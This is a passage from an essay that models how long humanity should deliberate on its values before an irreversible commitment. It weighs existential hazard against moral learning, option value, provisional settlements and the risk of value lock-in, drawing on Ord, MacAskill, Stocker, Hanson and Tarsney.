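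When the risk of catastrophe is high, not knowing whether the curve is exponential or a power law does little harm. At a hazard of 0.1%, a civilisation that stopped deliberating after 170 years because it expected an exponential curve would lose only about a tenth of a percentage point of expected value if the curve was actually a power law.

With λ alone, stopping too early loses far more than waiting too long. A civilisation on the power law that stopped after 1,700 years would lose almost 3% of the best achievable future, while one on the exponential curve that waited 500,000 years would lose only about 0.01% of its resources. Anyone unsure about the shape of the curve should therefore lean towards waiting, provided the world really is that safe.

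That condition is extremely hard to meet. If the hazard were 1 in a million a year, waiting 500,000 years would carry a 39% chance of catastrophe. The best stopping times at that hazard are about 850 years on the exponential curve and 7,000 years on the power law. To justify the longest waits, a civilisation would need to measure a very small risk accurately, and a few centuries without a disaster would be far too little evidence that the risk was so small.

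The calculation can also be used to find the hazard at which a proposed length of deliberation would be best. *Long reflection* lists proposals ranging from centuries to millions of years. Three hundred years would be best at a hazard of about 1 in 3,900 a year on the exponential curve, or about 1 in 2,800 a year on the power law, and neither would be an extraordinary level of safety.

Deliberating for ten thousand years is never best on the exponential curve with k at 1%, because the last improvements would be too small to make up for the galaxies lost by waiting, even with no risk of catastrophe. On the power law, it is best if the hazard is about 1 in 2 million a year. A million years is too long on both curves, since by then the yearly gain on the power law is only about a quarter of λ, the share of galaxies lost each year. A million years can be best on the square-root curve, which is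 slower still, but only if the hazard is about 1 in 600 million a year.

The case for the longest proposals therefore requires both that humanity has become almost perfectly safe and that it would still be making worthwhile moral discoveries after thousands of years. On these curves, near-perfect safety alone supports deliberating for a few centuries to perhaps two millennia, and slow, continuing discovery alone supports only a century or two.

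### Speeding up learning and danger

AI could make people learn faster, but it could also bring dangerous technologies sooner. Suppose both rates rise a hundredfold, the learning rate k from 1% to 100% a year and the hazard h from 0.1% to 10% a year. The shortfall at stopping, h/(k + h), is still 9.1%, because both rates have grown by the same factor. The best length of deliberation falls from 170 years to 1.7 years, and the chance of catastrophe before deliberation ends is still about 16%.

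If a civilisation learns a hundred times faster but the risk of catastrophe per unit of time is also a hundred times higher, it ends up with the same values and takes the same total risk in a hundredth of the time. A short deliberation is therefore not necessarily careless, and faster learning does not improve the outcome if the risk rises in proportion.

If learning alone sped up a hundredfold, the best deliberation would last about six years, with a final shortfall of 0.1% and a 0.6% chance of catastrophe. *For A Deep Reflection* expresses hope for a reflection of only a few years, which is close to this result. If the hazard alone sped up a hundredfold, the civilisation should commit at once and accept a 50% shortfall.

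Some dangers would probably speed up and others would not. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, separates dangers that build up each month a system is in use from dangers that come with each advance in capability, however quickly it happens. Faster progress brings more of the second kind each year but gives the first kind less time to do damage. It also leaves less time for threats unconnected with AI, such as asteroids, which do not arrive more often when people think faster.

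Suppose half of the original 0.1% hazard rises a hundredfold along with learning and the other half stays the same. The total hazard is then 5.05% a year. The best deliberation lasts about 2.3 years, ends with a shortfall of 4.8% and carries an 11% chance of catastrophe. Both the shortfall and the chance of catastrophe are lower than with the original 170 years of deliberation, even though each year is about 50 times as dangerous.

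The result is very different if some parts of deliberation cannot speed up, and Torges argues that changes in what people value cannot. As a rough illustration, suppose AI removes half of the initial shortfall immediately, while people work through the other half at the old rate of 1% a year. With the hazard still at 0.1%, the best length of deliberation falls only from 170 years to about 101.

If AI removes half of the initial shortfall, it saves only 69 years, the time people would have taken to remove that half on an exponential curve. The civilisation should still stop at a shortfall of 9.1%, so AI would have to remove about 82% of the initial shortfall before immediate commitment was the best choice. In a safer world with a hazard of 0.01%, it would have to remove about 98%. So the safer the world is, the more of the shortfall AI must remove to justify a plan to finish in weeks or months.

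A higher hazard would also make immediate commitment the best choice, because waiting for people to learn more would be too dangerous. Suppose AI halves the shortfall at once but raises the hazard tenfold, to 1% a year, while people keep learning at their old pace. The civilisation should then commit immediately with a shortfall of 25%, which gives an expected value of 75% of the best achievable future. Without AI, the expected value would have been about 77%, so the civilisation would be slightly worse off despite having corrected half its moral errors.

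## Which risks count against waiting

The constant-hazard rule assumes that commitment ends the danger, so it counts the whole risk of catastrophe against every year of deliberation. Commitment might end the danger if it meant handing the world's defences to a reliable AI system, but fixing a set of values does not in itself stop an asteroid or a pandemic. A risk counts against deliberation only to the extent that commitment would reduce it, or that waiting means going without something better in the meantime.

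### The hazard before and after commitment

We can extend the rule to separate these two effects, though this extension is an illustration, not a published model. Let h₀ be the yearly hazard during deliberation, h₁ the constant yearly hazard after commitment, and u the value of a year of life during deliberation. V(t) is now the value of each year after commitment if humanity fixes its values at time t. We ignore λ, the loss of cosmic resources.

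With a constant hazard of h₁, a civilisation lasts 1/h₁ years on average, so committing at time t is worth V/h₁ to a civilisation that gets that far. The total expected value is

W(t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−h₀s) · u ds + e^(−h₀t) · V(t)/h₁,

where the integral is the value of life while people deliberate. Another year of waiting adds u, raises the value of the later future by V′/h₁, and puts V/h₁ at risk at the rate h₀. At the best stopping time these balance, which gives

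V′/V = h₀ − h₁ · (u/V).

The same condition is easier to interpret when written as

V′/V = (h₀ − h₁) + h₁ · (1 − u/V).

Here h₀ − h₁ is the hazard that commitment removes. The rest of the expression is the remaining hazard multiplied by the share of yearly value that people go without while they wait.

If commitment ends the risk, h₁ is practically zero and the condition is the old rule, V′/V = h₀.

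If commitment leaves the risk unchanged and life during deliberation is as good as life afterwards, the right-hand side is zero. The civilisation should deliberate for as long as its values are improving at all, even at a hazard of 1% a year. Similarly, suppose someone with a weak heart takes a year to choose a career. They lose nothing by taking the year if the risk to their heart is the same in any job and they enjoy the year as much as a year of work.

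Commitment might also leave the risk unchanged but open up a vastly larger future, for example by allowing people to settle the galaxy. Then u/V is close to zero, and the whole hazard counts against waiting again, because each year of delay is another chance to die out before the most valuable part of history has begun.

The table applies the condition to a civilisation on the exponential curve, starting at 50% with a learning rate of 1% and a hazard of 0.1% a year during deliberation. All the numbers are illustrative.

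| Yearly hazard after commitment | Value of a year while deliberating | Best length of deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 170 years |
| 0.1% | practically zero | 170 years |
| 0.1% | 50% of the best achievable | 240 years |
| 0.1% | 90% of the best achievable | 400 years |
| 0.1% | the same as after commitment | no limit |

Commitment could even increase the danger, for instance if a rush to settle space led to war. If it raised the hazard from 0.1% to 0.2% a year and life were otherwise equally good, waiting would be worthwhile even if values were getting worse by up to 0.1% a year.

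### Risks that build up and risks that come once

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition, from transition risks, which come from a single event such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. Waiting longer increases state risk. But if humanity must eventually go through a dangerous transition and would be no better prepared later, the danger is the same whenever the transition happens, so it doesn't affect the choice of date. If preparation helps, the transition is a reason to wait, as in Binder's model.

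Natural disasters are a clear example of state risk, but a small one by Ord's estimates. The paper cites his figures of about 1 in a million per century for asteroids and 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks combined, which is 1 in a million per year. If commitment would remove only these risks, many centuries of deliberation would be worthwhile even with a vast future at stake.

It is much harder to tell whether human-made risks count against waiting. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2019), Tarsney expects a civilisation spread over many stars to survive nearly all natural catastrophes and to have some protection against human-made ones. He also points out that nobody 200 years ago could have imagined the existential risks that worry people most today. Someone who wants to settle space early for safety has to assume that the dangers of the far future will not spread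 to the new settlements.

### Later events that cancel a gain

Deliberating for centuries would not be worthwhile if something wiped out the result soon afterwards. Tarsney's paper contains a model of this problem, although he built it to compare two uses of $1 million. One is helping poor people now, and the other is very slightly raising the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in 1,000 years.

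The second use has an effect only until what he calls an exogenous nullifying event. This is a later event, unconnected with the original choice, after which it no longer matters what anyone chose. A negative event might be a war that destroys the civilisation anyway. A positive one might be the arrival of another civilisation that would have taken humanity's place. If such events occur at a constant rate r, the chance that the choice still matters after t years is e^(−rt), and its expected value is

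p · ∫ v(t) · e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the gain in probability that the money buys and v(t) is the yearly value at stake. If people settle the stars at a steady speed, v grows roughly with the cube of time. If they stay on Earth, it is constant.

Thornley's *Summary* gives the results from a later version of the paper. Long-term spending does more good than immediate help if r is below about 0.000135 a year with space settlement, or 0.000000012 a year without it. Tarsney deliberately chose pessimistic inputs. With less pessimistic ones, the threshold without settlement rises to about 0.006 a year.

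Tarsney adds in a note to the published version, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, that the model could also apply to lasting improvements in moral values. But it can't be applied unchanged to the question of when to stop deliberating, because it compares a distant benefit with a near one, and later catastrophes reduce only the distant one. In the stopping problem, a catastrophe after commitment would destroy the future whether its values were excellent or mediocre, so the risk of one lowers the gain from deliberation and the loss from dying early in the same proportion. This is why h₁ affects the stopping condition only through u, the value people enjoy in the meantime.

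An event that replaces a civilisation's values without destroying the civilisation reduces the benefit of deliberating beforehand. If the values humanity fixes shape only 1% of the future's total value before a revolution replaces them with unrelated ones, improving them by 10% would improve the whole future by only 0.1%. A catastrophe during the wait would still destroy all of that future. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, deliberation would therefore have to improve values by 10% a year to be worth the risk. The case for a long deliberation depends on its results being very durable.

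We can also use Tarsney's figures to estimate when the future after commitment would be vastly larger than the present. His 2019 draft assumes that settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, an average star supports 300 million people, and Earth still supports about six billion. If we treat r as the hazard after commitment, then at 1% a year the civilisation would probably end before it had settled much, and settling other stars would add only about 3% to the value of life on Earth. At 0.1% a year it would add about 28 times Earth's value, and at 0.01% about 28,000 times. A civilisation that expects to remain in great danger after commitment therefore has little to gain by hurrying into space.

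### When the danger is falling

Comparing gains and losses one year at a time can go badly wrong if the hazard is high now but falling.

Suppose again that commitment ends the danger, that V follows the curve 1 − 0.5e^(−0.01t), and that the hazard starts at 2% a year and falls by 5% of its current level each year. In the first year, deliberation would improve V by about 1%, which is less than the 2% hazard. Under the rule, the civilisation should commit immediately, which gives an expected value of 50%.

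| Years of deliberation | Chance of surviving | V, if the civilisation survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 22 | 77% | 60% | 46% |
| 63 | 68% | 73% | 50% |
| 100 | 67% | 82% | 55% |
| 200 | 67% | 93% | 62% |
| 500 | 67% | 99.7% | 67% |

For the first 22 years, waiting makes things worse, as the rule implies. After that the hazard is so low that every further year helps, and by year 63 the civilisation has made up the loss. The yearly hazards add up to only 40%, which leaves a 67% chance of never suffering a catastrophe, while V almost doubles. A civilisation that looked only one year ahead would not wait through the first 22 years, so it would miss the later gains. Looking only one year ahead causes no such error on these curves when the hazard rises steadily, because once waiting stops being worthwhile it never becomes worthwhile again.

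Whether waiting is better than committing at once depends on how quickly the hazard falls. If the hazard starts at 2% a year, it must fall by at least about 2.9% of its current level each year for waiting to be better. If it fell by only 2% of its current level each year, the chance of surviving a long deliberation would be about 37%, and no improvement in values could make up for that.

The hazard must also fall far enough. If it levelled off at 0.1% a year instead of falling towards zero, the best plan would be to deliberate for about 170 years, with an expected value of 52%. If it levelled off at 0.2%, committing immediately would be better. A fairly small error about where the hazard will level off could therefore reverse the decision, and people in a dangerous period may well persuade themselves that the danger will pass.

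### Safety before reflection

The hazard in this example falls by itself, but in reality people would have to work to reduce it, so Ord's advice to reach existential security first and reflect afterwards makes sense. Work on safety protects all later deliberation, and moral progress is worth nothing if civilisation doesn't survive.

Suppose that the hazard stays at 2% a year unless people work full-time on safety, and that they learn nothing about ethics while they do. If they spend a century on safety and the hazard again falls by 5% a year, it ends at about 0.013%. If it then stays there, they should deliberate for about another 360 years. This plan has an expected value of 63%, although V stays at 50% for the first century. If they spent that century on ethics instead, they would have only a 14% chance of surviving it.

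Safety work and moral philosophy may not need to happen in a strict order. Some people are better suited to philosophy than to preventing pandemics, and some moral questions bear on safety itself, such as how much freedom people should give up for protection. But while the risk of catastrophe is high, a year of moral progress has to be very valuable to compete with a year of progress on safety.

MacAskill's more recent target is less demanding. His Forethought essay lists very low catastrophic risk among the things that would benefit a society whatever its aims, but a footnote defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If we equate that outcome with the best achievable future, the civilisation in the table would qualify on its first day, while still facing a one-in-three chance of catastrophe. A society can therefore be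 a viatopia without having reached existential security.

### Control strong enough to stop everyone

Reducing the hazard from outside may create new hazards. Stocker takes nuclear war as an example, because people understand the technology well and the danger comes mostly from politics. Eliminating that danger, he argues, would require a radically different political order, perhaps a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But the long reflection was supposed to examine decisions like whether to create such an order. The same goes for enhancing human intelligence, which MacAskill suggests might happen before the reflection begins. Stocker thinks later generations might be able to repair damage to the environment, but he doubts that they could undo human enhancement or some political changes.

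He also expects people to defect. A group might decide that being first to explore the galaxy is worth more to it than the better values that would come from waiting. If others expect this, they have less reason to hold back, which can itself cause the pause to fail. He argues that preventing this would take authoritarian institutions. A reflection of 10,000 years would also require some 500 generations to make sacrifices for distant descendants. Much longer lives would let the participants see the end of it, but whether to extend lives that far is another question to settle during the reflection.

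Hanson's objection is broader because it covers ordinary social change. Small local choices often push in the same direction, and within a few decades they can produce changes that are enormously expensive to reverse. For example, no single decision made modern cities dependent on cars, but rebuilding them all would be a vast project. Preventing such changes for centuries would require much more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks that control would amount to a world government. People would grow used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

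If the reflection never ended, the loss would depend on what life was like during it. Stocker asks why people who could sustain a philosophical project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. If their lives were as good as any that could follow, the stopping condition would give them no reason to stop. But if they were giving up a galaxy of flourishing lives, never ending the reflection would lose nearly all of the future's value.

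To illustrate how to weigh these dangers, suppose a civilisation without a global authority faces a hazard of 0.5% a year. An authority would cut this to 0.05%, but would have a 0.2% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, which we count as no better than extinction. The total hazard would fall to 0.25% a year. On the exponential curve, the best length of deliberation would rise from about 41 years to 92, and the expected value from 54% to 64%.

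Setting up the authority also carries a transition risk. The improvement from 54% to 64% would justify at most a 14% chance that the authority became a permanent tyranny at the outset. The limit would be lower if tyranny were worse than extinction. Stocker and Hanson give good reason to think the risk could be large, but neither estimates it, so their arguments don't show that it would exceed a limit like this one.

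*Long reflection* draws a more cautious conclusion from their objections. If reducing existential risk always closes off some moral options, security and reflection may not be separate stages. People would then have to judge each safety measure partly by what it prevents humanity from reconsidering later.

### Stagnation

Other critics worry that a society that halted growth and expansion would become worse at thinking. People who misunderstand the world do badly in war and trade. Without that pressure, ideas could spread mainly because believing them was pleasant or showed loyalty to a group, or because disagreeing with them was socially risky. And if the economy stopped growing, one person could gain only at another's expense, so people would have more reason to use moral arguments to win disputes over resources.

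These critics point to Japan, which largely shut itself off from the world under the Tokugawa shoguns and, as far as they know, made no great intellectual advance as a result. One case is weak evidence, especially since the shoguns were not trying to improve the country's philosophy.

Competition also rewards practical knowledge more reliably than moral knowledge. An army that misjudges the range of its guns will lose, but slave-owning empires won many wars despite their moral error. The critics reply that engineering and trade teach habits of careful reasoning, which people can apply to ethics. That is a fair argument for keeping science and markets going during the reflection, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to settle distant galaxies first.

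Stocker also doubts whether people can do philosophy in isolation from the pressures of their time. Thucydides's history has lasted more than two thousand years, but it is about a war he lived through. The participants in a long reflection would have their own society to defend, as Aristotle did when he defended slavery. For instance, if they had reached safety by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, they might be slow to conclude that those systems had mattered.

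MacAskill hopes migration would give people some evidence about which societies are better. The critics answer that a society may be pleasant only because it lives off others. MacAskill also suggests limiting each country's population so that none can dominate the rest. Such limits could stop people from moving to the countries they liked best, which would remove the evidence from migration.

In the model, stagnation would slow learning or make values drift faster, which could cancel the benefit of greater safety. Suppose the global authority in the earlier example halved the learning rate as well as the hazard. The expected value would fall back to 54%, because on this curve it depends only on the ratio of the hazard to the learning rate. Any risk in setting up the authority would then be a net loss.

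### Replies from defenders

In *The Precipice*, Ord guesses that the safest arrangement would have only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. He does not propose a single world state and worries, like his critics, that a more centralised government could lock in bad values. His proposal also allows most kinds of progress to continue, so the stagnation critique applies mainly to a stricter pause than the one he describes.

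Some defenders also think Hanson counts too many changes as irreversible. A reflection could allow changes that would be very hard to undo and forbid only those that nobody could undo, such as sending self-replicating probes too far away for anyone to recall. Hanson replies that hardly anything short of extinction is strictly irreversible, so the two kinds of change differ only in the resources needed to undo them. But that is a good reason to treat them differently. A rule against a few kinds of launch would need far less policing than a rule against social change.

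People could prevent endless reflection by agreeing beforehand on a time limit, or on how to divide resources between moral views if they still disagreed at the end. A fixed limit would be crude, because nobody knows in advance how fast people will learn. They might instead continue as long as new arguments were changing many minds. But in the society Hanson fears, that test would fail if people kept changing their minds without improving their values.

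MacAskill presents the long reflection as an ideal in the passages of *What We Owe the Future* quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He allows that lock-in may be unavoidable, in which case humanity should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). This partly answers Stocker. Even if humanity has to make large political choices before it can deliberate safely, it can prefer those that leave room for later correction, such as provisional arrangements.

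The disagreement over stagnation is partly about what changes people's moral views. In Patel's interview *Will MacAskill*, MacAskill calls the pull of good moral arguments "a weak force", and he wants the reflection to give it time to work. His critics fear that in a quiet world, fashion and group loyalty would influence people more than good arguments would. Neither side has direct evidence, because no society has tried to spend centuries on moral inquiry under safe conditions.

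Stocker thinks the best answer to his own objections is to make the reflection much shorter. He cites an estimate that all human thought so far amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, while a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second. If more computation can solve ethics, such a machine might finish within days, before anyone had much reason to defect. But humanity would face the same dangers and rivalries while building the machine, without yet having the answers.

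## Irreversible and provisional commitments

The stopping times so far are for a civilisation that deliberates and then makes one irreversible choice. Many real commitments are less final. Humanity could adopt a constitution for a year, or settle one star system and leave the rest alone. The easier a choice is to undo, the less people need to know before making it.

### Clearing a forest

In the 1970s, economists studying land use worked out how irreversibility affects the timing of decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when the development is permanent and its later benefits are uncertain. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry found that planners who replace uncertain benefits with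 their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

An example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, shows why. A country could convert a forest to farmland, but nobody knows yet whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the forest is equally likely to be worth 200 in the second period, if it contains the information, or 20, if it doesn't.

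| Choice today | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| Keep it for ever | 10 | 200 or 20 | 120 |
| Keep it for now, then decide | 10 | 200 or 100 | 160 |

Someone who compared only the first two rows would clear the forest. But if the country waits, it can keep the forest if it turns out to be valuable and clear it if not. If F is the forest's value in the second period and G is the farm's, the option value of keeping the forest is

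E[max(F, G)] − max(E[F], G) = 150 − 110 = 40.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that this difference is never negative, using the same inequality as Good's theorem on free information.

Option value raises the return needed to justify acting now. If the country had to make a permanent decision today, clearing would be better as long as it brought in more than 20 in the first period. Because the country can wait, clearing has to bring in more than 60, and the extra 40 is the option value.

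Irreversibility also comes in degrees. The OECD notes that a secondary forest may grow back on cleared land, though with different ecological features. If the country could regrow a forest worth 150 after learning that the original would have been worth 200, clearing today would be better as long as it brought in more than 35 in the first period. A partly reversible step therefore needs less justification than a permanent one, but more than a fully reversible one.

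### What the forest model assumes

Waiting has no option value if people learn nothing by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that in Arrow and Fisher's model the information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. If people could learn what they need only by developing some of the land, they would have a reason to do so. Some moral knowledge may also come only from experience. Nobody can be sure what life in a new kind of society is like until somebody has lived in one, which is an argument for small, reversible experiments.

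In the forest example, the uncertainty is about facts. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applies the same idea to uncertainty about what people will want, which is closer to moral deliberation. But a change in what people want is not necessarily an improvement, so the option is valuable only to the extent that we trust the people who will use it.

Keeping options open can sometimes mean doing more at the start. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain that the original irreversibility result covers all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in proportion to the investment. When people can choose how much to invest, the prospect of learning can sometimes justify a larger initial investment. In one of their examples, a firm must buy machines before it knows its product's price but can hire workers afterwards.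 Under some conditions, the firm should buy more machines if it expects to learn the price before hiring. Narain and colleagues think genuine exceptions to the irreversibility effect are unusual. Still, a civilisation might benefit from building laboratories and computers before it knows what to use them for.

The forest model also leaves out any damage from waiting. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) describes two irreversibilities in pollution policy. Society can't recover the money it spends on the policy, which is a reason to wait, but pollution does lasting damage, which is a reason to act.

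In his example, a policy with a one-off cost of $2 billion would end a steady flow of pollution that does $20 of damage per ton each year. In ten years, the damage per ton will change permanently to either $10 or $30 a year, with equal probability. By a standard calculation, adopting the policy now has a net benefit of $0.5 billion. But waiting ten years, and then adopting the policy only if the damage is high, is better by another $87 million. This assumes that 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears each year. If only 1% disappears, the damage lasts longer, and adopting the policy now is better than waiting by $162 million.

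A civilisation can't undo a final commitment to a set of values or a catastrophe that strikes while it deliberates. Option value alone therefore can't show that it should wait.

We also should not add option value to the earlier calculations separately, because V(t) already includes the benefit of choosing later with better information. But those calculations leave out the freedom to change the date.

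### Deciding again every year

So far, the civilisation has picked its stopping date at the start. It could instead decide again each year whether to stop. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) argues that, as a general rule, a business should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

Fisher presents this as a comparison between the value of investing now and the "continuation value", which is what the firm can expect if it waits and then makes the best choice. We can adapt his formula by replacing the firm's interest rate with the risk of catastrophe. If W is the value of the civilisation's present position, then

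W = max{V, (1 − h) · E[W′]},

where W′ is the value of its position a year later, after whatever it has learned in the meantime. If V is larger than the other term, it should commit. Otherwise it should deliberate for another year and compare again. Because W′ already assumes good decisions in all later years, this rule avoids the errors that come from looking only one year ahead.

The freedom to change the date is most valuable when the learning rate or the hazard is uncertain. The earlier civilisation gave deliberation a 50% chance of working, with a learning rate of 1% if it did. If it could never find out whether deliberation works, its best plan was to commit after about 130 years, with an expected value of 60% of the best achievable future. If it instead finds out after 30 years, it can commit immediately if deliberation doesn't work and continue to year 170 if it does, which raises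 the expected value to 63%.

Uncertainty about the hazard can matter much more. Suppose a civilisation on the same exponential curve thinks its yearly hazard is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%. The average is slightly over 1%, so under the constant-hazard rule it should commit immediately, for an expected value of 50%. No other fixed date does better. But if it could learn the true hazard within ten years, it should wait to find out. It would deliberate for 392 years if the hazard was 0.01% and commit in year ten if it was 2%. This plan has an expected value of 70%, and it would still be better than committing immediately if learning the hazard took 140 years.

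These numbers are invented, and a civilisation would need evidence to estimate the real ones. If it began 50% confident that it was safe, ten years without a catastrophe would raise its confidence to only 55%, because it would probably survive ten years even at a hazard of 2% a year. It would learn more from inspecting weapons laboratories, studying near misses and testing its defences. Research on how dangerous the world is can therefore be very valuable to a civilisation that doesn't know whether it has time to think.

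### Deliberating about how long to deliberate

These calculations take time and judgement. Deciding how long to deliberate itself requires deliberation, and humanity may first have to decide how long to spend on that. If every stage required an earlier one, nobody could begin.

People don't need to decide how long to deliberate before they start. Plans to deliberate for a century or a millennium begin with the same first year, and people are already deliberating while they argue about which to choose. For now, they only need to decide whether to continue.

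Debating when to commit is also worthwhile only while it might improve the decision. On the exponential curve, at a hazard of 0.1% a year, committing 70 years too early loses less than three percentage points of expected value. A rough estimate of the best date would therefore be enough, and a few experts could work on it while everyone else kept working on ethics.

But putting off the question is a decision to wait, which could be a serious mistake in a very dangerous world. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% a year, a civilisation that should commit immediately would lose a third of its expected value by spending a decade on the question, even if its values improved in the meantime. In that case, people need a rough rule they can apply quickly, such as committing, at least provisionally, when the danger clearly outweighs anything they could learn.

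People also have to use their present values to judge whether another year of deliberation would improve those values. Reviewing the decision every year gives an overconfident group more chances to change its mind, but the group still has no independent standard for judging its values.

### Starting with a month

Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, a short post by MacAskill, proposes reaching a long reflection through a series of short ones. His first example is a one-month pause in developing the most advanced AI, which the leading country could perhaps impose on itself without losing its lead. By the end of the month, its leaders might see that they needed another month, and later a few months more.

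In his second example, the leading country calls a global constitutional convention once people have built human-level AI that does what they intend. Delegates from every country have one month to write a constitution for the world after AGI, covering questions such as who may use resources in space and what rights AI systems should have. If a month is too short, they can adopt a temporary constitution for one year and then renegotiate it. They can keep extending it for as long as they have good reason to, which might be a few months or thousands of years.

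In *Idea*, MacAskill (2026) describes how such a convention would begin. Experts would use technical benchmarks to define a threshold in AI progress in advance, and a panel would confirm when AI systems had crossed it. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and call the convention.

The proposal starts by asking for a month, which is much easier to agree on than a thousand years. The people who decide on each extension will know more than anyone does today and will have better AI advisers. The plan also largely removes the regress about timing, because nobody ever has to settle the total length. Extensions can add up quickly too. If the first agreement lasted a month and each later one lasted twice as long as the one before, eleven agreements would cover about 170 years.

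MacAskill also hopes that reflection will deepen as it goes on, because leaders who reflect a little may realise they should reflect much more. This is plausible for leaders who start with doubts, but those without them might spend the month collecting arguments for what they already believed.

### Entrenchment, endless renewal and defection

MacAskill warns that dictators could use the same method. A world government that can probably hold power for ten years may use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A minimal set of shared norms could likewise lead step by step to a far more complete lock-in without anyone planning it.

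Repeatedly extending a government's rule makes it permanent only if the extensions become more reliable over time. Ten terms that start at ten years and double each time would last 10,230 years. If the government had a 10% chance of losing power in each term, it would have only a 35% chance of completing all ten. If the risk instead started at 10% and halved with every term, the government would have an 81% chance of never losing power. The same mathematics describes how humanity could survive Ord's shrinking existential risks and how a possibly tyrannical government could remain in power.

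A temporary constitution could become entrenched in the same way, because the people it puts in power will have a large say in its renewal. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) recommends reauthorisation clauses for major international laws, so that they lapse unless governments renew them. This prevents laws from surviving through inertia. But if the alternative to renewal is a return to an arms race, the delegates may renew a bad constitution year after year out of fear. A better clause would specify a safe fallback, such as keeping the ban on dangerous weapons in force while everything else lapsed.

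The convention could also go on too long. Each renewal can seem reasonable when one more year adds little danger, and delegates who enjoy their position have a personal reason to find new questions. The delegates could instead stop too soon if they renewed the constitution only when they expected progress within the next term.

Defection is the most immediate danger. If the leading country is six months ahead, it can pause for one month and stay ahead, but after six months a rival that never paused will have caught up. A longer pause therefore requires other countries to pause too, in ways everyone can verify. A convention might use its first month to arrange this. If it failed, the leader would have to choose between giving up its lead and resuming development with most of the questions still open.

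### A settlement that may become permanent

An interim settlement could be worth a large risk of entrenchment if it made the world much safer. Suppose governments agree to police the most dangerous technologies and to postpone colonizing space while the moral debate continues. The example below uses the exponential curve from the section on constant risk, with a starting value of 50% and a learning rate of 1%, so its numbers are illustrative.

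Without the settlement, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year. The best plan is then to commit once, after about 170 years, which has an expected value of 0.77. The settlement cuts the risk to 0.01% a year. If it stays open to revision, people can deliberate for about 392 years, and the expected value rises to 0.95. If it is entrenched from the start, humanity keeps its present values forever, and the future is worth 0.5.

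Let q be the chance of entrenchment. The settlement is better if

0.95 · (1 − q) + 0.5 · q > 0.77,

which holds as long as q is below about 41% (using unrounded values). Humanity could therefore accept quite a high chance that a temporary arrangement became permanent.

That limit applies to the whole life of the settlement. If governments renew the settlement every year, it could become entrenched at any renewal. Assuming that entrenchment always returns humanity to a value of 0.5, the settlement is worthwhile only if the chance of entrenchment at each renewal is below about 0.23%. At 1% per renewal, the expected value would be 62%, compared with 77% without a settlement. If entrenchment instead fixed the values people had reached by then, late entrenchment would do much less harm and the limit would be higher. Longer terms would mean fewer renewals, but people would have to live with a bad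 settlement for longer.

Renewing the settlement for too long can also cancel its benefit. If governments renewed it for 2,000 years before committing, its expected value would fall from 95% to 82%, because even a hazard of 0.01% a year adds up. After about 2,660 years, the settlement would be no better than none.

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a similar choice. Terrorists have acquired advanced bioweapons, and forming a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and permanently make the future 5% less valuable. Forming the government would be a mistake, since humanity would lose 5% of the future's value to save an expected 1%. But people might be able to dissolve the government after the danger has passed. If the 5% loss occurs only when the government becomes permanent, forming it is worthwhile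 as long as the chance of that is below 20%.

### Values that become fixed by default

The comparison so far assumes that nothing becomes permanent before people reach a settlement, but countries and companies will keep making choices that limit later ones. MacAskill warns in Forethought's viatopia essay that without a positive vision, society may default to whatever markets and geopolitics produce, and he sees little reason to expect a result close to the best.

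*Beyond Existential Risk* describes two ways values could be locked in. First, AGI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely because, unlike human officials, they could copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and compare their current goals with the originals. Second, space could be divided permanently among those who reach it first. Interstellar distances may make a star system much easier to defend than to attack, so the first to arrive could keep it, and their values would persist there. According to the essay, lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

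A civilisation may lose most of its choices without making any formal commitment, and well before anything is technically permanent. The essay counts a civilisation as locked in once it is on a path it is extremely unlikely to leave. A government that gained control for ten years shortly before AGI arrived could already be on such a path.

Suppose that, in the settlement example, waiting without a settlement also carries a 0.3% yearly chance that somebody locks in values worth 0.5. The expected value of doing without the settlement then falls from 77% to 67%. Because this alternative is worse, humanity should accept up to a 62% chance of entrenchment, instead of 41%, if the settlement would prevent this lock-in.

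Preventing other people from committing may be enough to avoid default lock-in, without committing to a full set of values sooner. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and international limits on AI development that would give people more time. These measures temporarily restrict what people can do so that more choices stay open later. Where a lock-in is unavoidable, the essay recommends improving it, for example by ensuring that no single country or company controls the institutions that govern AGI.

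### Futures worse than extinction

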